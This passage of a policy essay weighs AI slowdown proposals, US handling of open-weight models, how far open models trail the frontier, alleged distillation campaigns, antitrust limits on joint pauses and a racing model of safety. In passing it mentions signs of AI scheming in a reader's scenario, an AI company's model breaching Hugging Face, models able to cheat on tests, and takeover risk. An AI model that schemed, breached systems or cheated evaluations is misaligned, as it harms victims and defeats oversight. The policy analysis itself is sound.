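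AI 2040 favours limiting algorithms on the grounds that bigger models are a safer route to high capability than cleverer ones. A very large model can reason in ordinary words that people can read, while a smaller one might reach the same level only by reasoning in "neuralese", strings of numbers that nobody can follow. A secret project could also benefit from leaked algorithms, but it couldn't copy a data centre.

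Forethought leans towards freezing chips first because a freeze is easier to reverse than a buildup. A government that starts with few chips can build more if readable reasoning turns out to be essential, but one that starts by building would have to destroy equipment worth trillions of dollars to go back. This argument seems right if a takeoff is near. If progress is slow, a freeze on chips is the more expensive mistake, because hospitals and small firms would have to pay more to run even the models that already exist.

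Public research could also undermine limits on compute. A reader of the announcement argued that somebody will probably discover a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Under Plan A, the discoverer would have to publish it. The reader would rather restrict advanced research to people with security clearances and criminalize spreading the results, with Chinese and American officials stationed in each other's laboratories.

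The authors replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, though they were open to stricter rules if governments could limit that harm. Another participant pointed out that secrecy wouldn't keep the peace either, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew the algorithm, each could run it in secret without the other being able to check.

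Neither reply removes the danger. AI 2040 aims to keep progress reversible, and it favours progress from compute over progress from algorithms because nobody can recall an algorithm once it is out. Compulsory publication therefore works only as long as powerful algorithms need enormous data centres. One reader estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which would make the plan fairly safe for a while, but a single advance that does not could be enough to defeat it. Regulators would need some way to delay publication of a result that made small computers dangerous, even though each delay would weaken the inspection that openness allows.

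### Scenario scrutiny

AI 2040 presents its plan as a story because its authors believe most AI policy proposals fail "scenario scrutiny", a test in which an advocate writes a detailed and plausible account of the proposal succeeding. Gaps in the account reveal steps that probably won't happen or side effects that the advocate had ignored. Even a simple-sounding proposal to destroy a cheat's data centres, for example, requires the writer to decide where the data centres are, who gives the order and what happens to the factories.

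Friedman objects that AI 2040 assumes the hardest step. He argues that it can't test a policy properly if it simply stipulates the political change the policy depends on. Alexander openly acknowledges that in the story America makes only good choices while every other country behaves naturally. Such a scenario tests whether the later steps fit together, but it provides little evidence that anyone would take the first one. AI 2040's own odds of 3–15% are more informative on that point.

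*AI 2040* also says little about how the partners would settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* praises the move towards public science but calls the plan half a deal, because it makes compute visible without giving the partners a procedure for reaching decisions. An *AI 2040* author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. The author added that even a loose arrangement would be a significant improvement on none.

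A reader of the announcement wrote a scenario, as the authors had, to show what a loose arrangement might look like. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training method, and academics notice that its model seems smarter than before. The American regulator has 200 staff and is also handling complaints about bias and ocean life. By the time it raises the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the method. Signs of scheming appear a month later, but world leaders are busy with a war. The reader concludes that regulators couldn't slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and that the countries most willing to bend the rules would gain the most. His scenario is a guess, but it is more specific than anything the authors say about the problem.

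The test would be fairer if people applied it equally to every proposal. The AI Futures Project notes that nobody has worked through a rival plan in nearly as much depth, and that it would like to see such research. Until somebody does it, Plan A will have more visible faults than its rivals, partly because it has more detail to criticise.

### What it would cost if progress stalled

*AI 2040* covers slow progress only briefly. A reader of Astral Codex Ten wanted more on a world in which recursive self-improvement stalls. Alexander answers that if AI will bring only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and none of it matters much. It would matter, though, because governments would have paid for the plan by then. Mowshowitz, who takes the threat of superintelligence very seriously, thinks it would be a very large mistake to adopt anything as disruptive as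 Plan A if superintelligence wasn't coming before 2050.

If the two governments sign in 2029 because they expect a takeoff, and AI then follows the slowdown trajectory, the ceiling itself would cause no losses, because AI would never reach it. The year without training and the subsequent limits on algorithms would.

A rough estimate of the lost output assumes that AI adds half a percentage point a year to the growth of a world economy of about $120 trillion, half of it from new models and half from people finding uses for old ones. The year-long pause removes the 0.25 points from new models. If the later rules halve new models' contribution for ten years, growth is 0.125 points lower in each of those years. By the end, annual output is 1.5% lower than it would have been, and the total loss over the eleven years is about $12 trillion. Inspection adds little to this loss. Kokotajlo estimates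 that the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars and that each new data centre would cost 0.1–1% more.

Whether $12 trillion is too much depends on how likely a takeoff is. Suppose a takeover by misaligned AI counts as losing only ten years of world output, or $1,200 trillion, and ignore what a delay would cost if a takeoff happened.

| Effect of Plan A | Worth adopting if the chance of a takeoff is above |
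|---|---|
| Cuts the risk of a takeover by 47 points in a takeoff, as Lifland estimates | 2% |
| Cuts it by only 10 points | 9% |
| Cuts it by 10 points, but adds 1 point of risk if there would otherwise be no takeoff | 17% |

One extra percentage point of takeover risk is as bad as all the lost growth, so Forethought's objection about the stockpile matters more than the growth lost to a pause. A complete stall in AI progress would probably limit the stockpile too, because nobody would pay for a hundredfold increase in chips to run disappointing models. The plan could do more harm if progress continued, because companies would still want the chips, and without the stockpile they might never have caused an intelligence explosion.

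These figures don't include the effects on liberty and security. Ramez Naam, a technologist whose criticism Mowshowitz discusses, calls the plan's restrictions an unintentional recipe for authoritarianism. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander replies that governments already regulate drug factories closely without disturbing most people's lives, and that there are far fewer chip factories. This is a good answer about chips, but rules on which algorithms researchers may use would affect many more people. Both countries would also have placed much of their computing within a rival's reach, which could leave it exposed in a crisis unrelated to AI.

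Some of the plan would be useful even if AI progress stalled. Public research and dozens of competing companies are close to what Narayanan and Kapoor want for a world in which AI spreads slowly, and a government could support both without building in Mongolia or pausing training.

Governments can also prepare for a slowdown before they commit to one. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance. If a takeoff then seemed close, the two countries would already have the monitoring equipment that Alexander expects to take a year or two to develop. If progress stalled, they would have spent some money on unneeded inspection tools but wouldn't have stopped any training runs.

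## Open research: the US decision to monitor open-weight models

In July 2024 the US government chose to prepare for restrictions on open-weight models without yet imposing any. President Biden had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, how to handle powerful models whose weights anyone can download. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA compared three options: restricting such releases, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring because it had too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. A ban would also have cut off some of the evidence, because outsiders learn about open models by using them.

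### Collect, evaluate, act

The scheme in NTIA's *Recommendations* begins with a list of specific risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, officials would choose leading indicators, set a threshold for each indicator, and prepare possible responses. Many of the indicators would come from closed models. These usually gain an ability before open models do, so a government that tests them can see what open models will probably be able to do later.

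In the second step, officials would compare the indicators with the thresholds and track the "policymaking runway", NTIA's term for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. NTIA warned against relying on a single number such as a model's size. One of the criteria for models of concern in Biden's order was having tens of billions of parameters, but Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion, soon beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests.

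If an indicator reached its threshold, the government would consider acting. It could forbid all public access to a model, or forbid only the publication of its weights and let the developer sell access through its own servers. It could also act further downstream, for example by controlling dangerous materials.

Suppose the risk is that a model guides a novice through growing a pathogen. The indicator could be how much the best closed model raises novices' success rate in a supervised exercise with a harmless microbe, and the threshold could be a doubling of that rate. Once a closed model reached the threshold, no developer could publish the weights of a similar model until DNA suppliers screened every order.

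NTIA thought restrictions would be appropriate only when the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Marginal risk is the extra danger from publishing weights, compared with closed models and other tools people already have. Officials would need to show that attackers gain something they can't easily get elsewhere. Evidence that an open model can write a fraudulent email would not be enough, since closed models can write one too. Officials would also have to consider whether a downstream measure would work better, and a restriction might have to survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

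This standard is demanding, and NTIA did not set numerical thresholds for it. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) reports that the agency considered marginal risks and benefits extremely difficult to quantify, even with perfect forecasts of model performance. NTIA left the thresholds to the government, which by its own account lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks. Without thresholds, the policy committed the government to monitoring but not to any particular action.

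### What became of the monitoring

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, moved towards promoting openness by encouraging open models and leaving developers to decide whether to release them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Washington had come to see advanced open models as geostrategically valuable.

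The US AI Safety Institute, which NTIA had expected to do much of the testing, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and continued to test models. In November 2025 it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes tests of another Chinese open model on hacking, software, science and mathematics. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved building working cyberattacks, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did.

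This evidence is close to what NTIA wanted the government to collect. But CAISI presents it mainly as a comparison between China and the United States, and doesn't use it to set thresholds or responses. No agency appears to have published the list of risks, thresholds and responses that NTIA proposed.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models during the 30 days before release. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the resulting framework asks developers to voluntarily submit only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. American open-weight models are exempt at first, though the government might include them after a jump in capability. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check how large a jump that would take.

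Testing closed models first makes sense if they serve as an early warning. Exempting open models is harder to defend, because their developers can't fix faults in copies that others have already downloaded, as they could with a closed model after launch. A writer at Tech Policy Press opposes bans on open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

### Acting before release

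A government can restrict a closed model after release. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it couldn't verify every user's nationality. The restriction was crude, but it worked. If Anthropic had published the weights, the letter would not have stopped people from running copies they had already downloaded.

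A conditional policy for open weights therefore has to take effect before release, when officials know least about how people will use the model. Each release also gives up option value. In the earlier example, releasing a harmless model was worth 10 units and releasing a dangerous one cost 100, so immediate release was better than permanent secrecy if the probability of danger, *p*, was below about 9%. Now suppose that the developer can wait six months, that the delay costs 2 of the 10 units, and that testing in the meantime reveals whether the model is dangerous. Waiting is then worth 8 × (1 − *p*), and it beats immediate release when

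8 × (1 − *p*) > 10 − 110*p*,

which is true whenever *p* is above about 2%. At 5%, immediate release is worth 4.5 and waiting is worth 7.6. If testing would catch only half of dangerous models, the threshold is still below 4%. A developer can thus be right that release is worth more than secrecy and wrong to release today.

### How much warning there is

Recent estimates of the runway range from about two months to seven. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes the day a model's weights become public and counts back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a broad index. The research group Epoch AI uses an index of its own. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applies a similar method to hacking ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets models separate hacking tasks and also has them attack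 simulated networks, as it describes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | Overall | Amazon Ergo (American) | 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI | Overall | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | About 6 months |
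| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (Chinese) | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | 6–7 months |

The lag in cyber ability was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and the later figures suggest that it has since shortened. Raschka's overall figures show no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. Companies may also have had private models at the same level earlier, which would give a government with access to those models more warning.

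A model that is only a few months behind the leaders can be much less capable if the leaders have just improved sharply. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in July, while top American models averaged 76.2%.

But such a lead may not last. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the Chinese model matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Moonshot published the weights for anyone to download on 4 November, less than five months after the Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 on national security grounds.

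Five months is too little time to write a law from scratch. NTIA thought the government could impose some restrictions under existing powers, such as those over exports, but that others might need an act of Congress. The five months are useful mainly to a government that has already set the threshold, established its authority and trained its testers.

Even that might not be enough, as the release of the earlier Kimi K3 shows. Moonshot opened the model to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American testers examined it before the weights were published. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, TechInformed reports. Moonshot then published the weights. Officials had the evidence in time but no power to act on it, though the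 low score might have persuaded them to allow the release anyway.

These tests also don't measure marginal risk, or how many more real attacks would succeed because somebody published the weights. They measure what a model can do, whether it refuses, and sometimes what it costs. AISI put the price of one long simulated attack at about $85 with an older closed model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Open models help defenders too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach by OpenAI's AI. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI replies that attackers can change tactics in a week, but a hospital can't.

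### Bostrom on openness and racing

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, written well before there were strong open-weight models, Nick Bostrom considers openness about source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He separates the short-term effects of openness from the long-term ones.

Bostrom expects the short-term effects of open research to be mostly beneficial. More people can use an advance once its inventor publishes it, and one person's use of software doesn't leave less for anyone else. Companies also have their own reasons to publish some research, since taking part in open science helps their staff keep up with the field.

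Bostrom's main long-term worry is that openness could intensify a race to build superintelligence. A company with a six-month lead could spend two months on safety tests and still finish first. If openness cuts its lead to one month, the same tests would make it lose the race, so it may skip them. His concern is therefore partly about the length of the lead, which matters even if openness does not change when superintelligence arrives.

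Openness also has a long-term case. It could stop a small group from monopolising advanced AI, which is also an aim of antitrust. And if openness brings useful AI sooner, people alive today gain, especially those who are old or ill. Bostrom points out that whether openness is desirable may depend on whose welfare counts. For someone who gives equal weight to all future generations, a few years' delay matters little compared with a small change in the chance that humanity survives.

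Dean Ball, who helped write the AI Action Plan, thinks open weights slow AI progress by discouraging investment in frontier models, and calls them "inherently decelerationist." In his view, a company will spend less on training if customers can soon get something similar for much less. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) rejects this as a misunderstanding of how markets create value.

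Ball and Bostrom could both be right. Open weights could reduce the money available for the next frontier model while shrinking the leading developer's advantage. In that case, superintelligence would arrive later, but its developers would feel less able to pause. So far, frontier developers have kept buying enormous amounts of compute even though open rivals are only months behind, so the effect on investment can't be overwhelming.

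### Safety research, methods and weights

Bostrom thinks openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good in both the short and the long term. He is more worried about openness that helps competitors build capable systems. Applied to the three trajectories, his analysis suggests roughly the following policy:

| What a developer publishes | Slowdown | Continued progress | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
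| Safety research | Publish | Publish | Publish fast, except details that help a model cheat on tests |
| Methods for building more capable models | Publish | Publish most, but delay results that make dangerous abilities much cheaper | Withhold, unless every major developer must publish under inspection |
| Weights | Publish | Publish if similar open models already exist or defenders have had time to prepare | Withhold the most capable |

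Safety research becomes more valuable as progress speeds up, because every developer needs it and nobody has time to repeat another laboratory's work. But some of it also makes models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made models better behaved but also far more useful, which helped start the commercial race.

Publishing a method helps only those who can afford to train a model with it. The resulting delay before others can use it gives regulators a chance to control the necessary compute. This protection disappears if the method is so efficient that a small company can use it. Under a slowdown agreement like the one in *AI 2040*, compulsory publication helps enforcement, but without an agreement it mainly helps rivals catch up.

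Anyone who downloads published weights avoids the whole cost of training the model, though running it may still be expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter it would fill the memory of about 35 H100 chips. Few individuals own that many, but a company or a criminal group can rent them. On a takeoff trajectory, publishing the weights of a model that can do AI research would let any well-funded group start its own attempt at recursive self-improvement without first matching the leaders' training runs.

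If progress slows, withholding weights still hurts universities, small firms and defenders, but it prevents little harm because the models remain too weak for their irreversible release to be very dangerous.

### Distillation and the Chinese lead

The strongest open models are now Chinese, and American agencies say their developers rely heavily on American work. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). They allege that the companies sent millions of requests to American models through proxies that hid their origin, and collected billions of tokens (short pieces of text) in response. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but call these campaigns malicious and say they form the core of the companies' development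 strategy.

Restricting the release of weights would achieve less if Chinese companies stay close behind mainly through distillation, because they can distill American models that were never open. In that case, preventing distillation would increase the lag without any limit on publication. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes measures that Anthropic introduced in October, including one that stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. If the agencies are right about distillation and such measures work, the lag should grow in 2027. If it doesn't, either the measures failed or the Chinese companies depended less on distillation than the agencies think.

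Distillation also requires access to the leader's model. If a frontier developer kept its best systems internal, competitors could not distill them, so its lead could grow quickly in a takeoff. The published lag might still look short, because it is measured only between open models and closed models that the public can use.

### What a national restriction can achieve

An American ban on publishing weights would not bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.AI. NTIA recognised in 2024 that restrictions would depend largely on agreement between countries, and the case for that is stronger now. A writer at Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably couldn't slow China and would lead more of the world to build on Chinese models.

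A foreign substitute can change the result of the earlier calculation. Suppose a similar Chinese model will soon be available, so withholding a dangerous American model prevents only 10 units of harm instead of 100. If the benefits of American release stay the same, waiting six months is better than immediate release only when *p* is above 17%, up from 2%. But the Chinese model would also supply some of those benefits. If it supplied nine-tenths of them, the threshold would return to 2%, and the decision would matter a tenth as much. The argument for American openness therefore depends on benefits that a Chinese model can't provide, such as influence over standards or users' trust.

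This reasoning is strong for a model like Amazon Ergo, which scored 323 on Raschka's index when Kimi K3.1 Pro had already scored 337. Ergo's release probably added little danger, although an overall score might not reflect a particular skill in biology or hacking. The reasoning is much weaker for the best closed American models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, and publishing the weights of a model at that level would eliminate the runway.

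A national restriction on releasing model weights would be most useful for models that exceed every existing open model in a named dangerous ability, and it could cover only those. It could expire for each model once a comparable one was available elsewhere. The burden would be small, because the leading American companies mostly keep such weights private for commercial reasons. The rule would guard against a company later deciding to release them, and it would preserve a few months for defenders to prepare.

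A rule based on marginal risk can miss danger that builds up over many releases. Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model slightly better than the best American open model, an American company responds with one slightly better again, and they repeat this ten times. Each release may add almost no risk compared with the one before, yet together they can make a very dangerous ability available to everyone. Officials would need an absolute limit as well as a comparison with what is already available. However, once foreign developers passed that limit, an American rule could no longer keep the ability from becoming public.

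The US government has so far considered measures against the use of Chinese models more than limits on American releases. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes officials weighing procurement rules and security warnings. The Commerce Department had also examined putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to use their technology. Zhou found that the department had listed none of them over distillation by mid-October. Lawfare notes that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that officials were discussing in November whether to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. One such company is Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen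 for customer service.

Disclosure might lead some firms to switch suppliers, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading Qwen. Rules for cloud companies could do more against misuse, because most people would have to rent hardware to run the largest models, and a cloud company can refuse a suspicious customer even when the developer can't. Such rules would be less effective against a foreign government with its own data centres, or against misuse of smaller models that run on an ordinary computer.

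To control the release itself, governments would need Chinese developers to follow the same rule as American ones. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) look for a course between full openness and closure. One such compromise would require developers to offer a model through their own servers first and publish its weights only after a compulsory delay and independent tests. Moonshot already sold access to Kimi K3 for some days before the planned release of its weights. An agreement could extend that delay to several months for the most capable models and let regulators stop publication if a model failed the tests. Users would get the weights a little late if progress turned out to be slow. With fast progress, several months might not give defenders enough time, but regulators could at least act while the developer still had the only copy.

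## Antitrust when developers may need to slow down together

A government can order every developer to delay a release. If the developers agreed on the same delay among themselves, they might break the law, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less or to improve their products more slowly.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised something close to this. It worried that the last stage before AGI would become a race with no time for safety, so it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The typical trigger would be that the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

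OpenAI did not define such a project or name anyone to judge its chances. Some forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027, so a rival may already have reached the trigger, but OpenAI could disagree. The company's newer statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), has no such clause, as Euronews (2026) reported. Altman expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June.

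### Whether rivals may agree to stop

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, normally including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, which means they don't consider justifications.

OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the legal problem is OpenAI's assistance to the other project. That project would have to accept the help, and OpenAI's charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". A court could see this as two competitors agreeing that one will stop making a product. A full merger might be easier to defend, because courts judge mergers by their likely effect on competition, even though a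 merger permanently removes a competitor and a pause would leave all of them in business.

A joint pause has the same problem. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. If each company decides alone, there is little risk. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the scheme is easier to defend than a formal pact, although one company's failed test still stops another's work. A formal pact carries the most legal risk but is also the most likely to hold. The commitments and inspections that make it credible would help a plaintiff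 prove that an agreement exists.

Developers who agree to slow down may not be able to defend the agreement on safety grounds. In 1978, when engineers argued that they had banned competitive bidding because low bids would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called the argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a pause triggered by tests, since an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product, but no court has decided the question.

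European law is worded more strictly but leaves more room for a defence. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its examples include agreements to limit "technical development", which almost describes a joint slowdown. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examined fourteen forms of cooperation between AI companies and concluded that several could infringe this article.

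The EU's top court has already considered an agreement similar to the promise to stop competing. Irish beef processors had too much capacity, so they agreed that some firms would leave the industry and the rest would pay them. In 2008 the court held that this agreement had an anticompetitive object, even though the industry was in difficulty. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers' agreement made the air dirtier, which is a good reason not to assume that every agreement to slow technical progress is beneficial.

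Unlike a per se rule, Article 101 lets companies defend any agreement that meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or promote progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. Developers could argue that a short pause makes the eventual product safer and that they still compete to sell their existing models. They would find it harder to show that the restriction was necessary if a government could have ordered the same pause.

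### The September lawsuit

American companies now face a lawsuit over this. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. According to the complaint described in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies on behalf of other paying customers.

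The subscribers' case rests almost entirely on public statements, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for one. The subscribers present both remarks as proof that the companies knew the risk. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, and they don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They want an injunction and triple damages.

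The companies may well win an antitrust case. American courts require more than similar behaviour by competitors to find an illegal agreement, and a public statement that everyone should slow down does not commit anybody to a particular delay. But OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, which makes it harder to argue that each was acting alone. Anthropic later decided by itself to delay a training run, which should be lawful unless a court finds that it was carrying out an agreement.

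### Exemptions, guidance and a bill

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let companies share information about serious AI security risks and agree to delay the training, testing or release of AI. The risks include help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way likely to cause such harms.

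Companies that wanted to delay something together would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice naming the risk and the scope of the delay. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost solely to address that risk. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the risks overall.

The bill has some weaknesses. Companies must notify the department but don't need its approval, the notices are kept from the public, and the bill sets no limit on how long a delay can last. Its ban on price-fixing and dividing up markets covers information sharing but not agreed delays. The requirement that agreements be solely for safety should catch most abuses, but outsiders would have trouble checking an agreement they couldn't read.

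The bill would probably protect only half of OpenAI's old promise. The company could agree to stop if its sole purpose was to reduce a listed risk. It could also lend a rival staff and computers, but the rival could use them only for security work, so OpenAI could not lend its engineers to help finish a commercial AGI.

Supporters argue that antitrust uncertainty is already doing harm. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors' institute advised the bill's sponsors, quotes the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. He testified that antitrust concerns had kept the group's members from even discussing how to counter distillation. The agencies can review a proposed agreement in advance, but this often takes months.

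In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They are now working on new ones, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) notes. With new guidelines, companies would know what the federal agencies intend to prosecute, but they could still face lawsuits from states or private lawsuits like the one filed in September.

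The proposed exemption has many opponents. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption in November, though many wanted guidance. One said that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

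Regulation would avoid most of the legal problem, since companies that obey a binding order to stop are not conspiring. American law also generally lets competitors lobby together for such an order. But if the government will not act, companies are left with agreeing among themselves to slow down, which is risky under antitrust law.

### A race with more teams

Antitrust also affects how many developers there are. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of why that number might matter for safety. Each of *n* teams has a skill level *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That team's *s* is the probability of avoiding disaster.

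A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care which team wins safely. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, even its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *x* raises its chance of winning by *x*/*μ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *e* × *s* to it. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now less safe by *x*. The gain and the loss balance when

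*s* = *μ*/(*n* × *e*),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. More teams reduce safety because each is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. Hostility reduces safety too. A large *μ* raises it, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners achieves less.

If each team knows only its own skill, it chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), again up to a maximum of 1. If all teams know each other's skill, the leader can set *s* no higher than lead/*e*, because above that the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut safety and overtake. The average lead is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so it shrinks with every team that joins.

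With hostility at 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, *μ* = 1 | Five teams, *μ* = 1 | Two teams, *μ* = 4 | Five teams, *μ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own skill | 56% | 72% | 5% | 4% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, but not when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. The best of five teams is usually more skilled than the best of two, and it can use some of that advantage to be safer. When skill matters less (*μ* = 1), adding a third team reduces the danger only if hostility between the teams is very low, below 1/7.

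Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about themselves and each other. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see that cutting safety slightly would win the race, and the leader has to respond. In the table, the danger is never higher when teams know nothing than when they know something. But when *μ* is 1, knowing everyone's skill is safer than knowing only one's own, because a leader who sees a wide gap can be careful and still win.

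Real developers are somewhere between the last two rows. They can test each other's public models but know much less about the internal ones. Inspectors verifying a pause would probably reveal more. This need not be dangerous during the pause, because the agreement can forbid the cuts to safety that knowing more would otherwise encourage. But if the agreement collapsed, every company would know how far it was from the lead, and the agreement would no longer forbid those cuts.

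Reducing hostility between teams may work better than reducing their number. With *μ* at 1 and everyone's skill known, five teams with hostility of 0.1 have a 22% chance of disaster, compared with 42% for two teams with hostility of 0.5. So a government could keep five developers and still reduce the danger by letting them make agreements that give each a stake in the others' success. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival was an attempt at this.

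These percentages are only illustrations, because nobody has measured hostility between AI companies or the value of *μ*. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that one team wins everything and that precautions only slow a team down. In practice, safety work sometimes makes a product better, and customers may leave a careless company.

### One project or several

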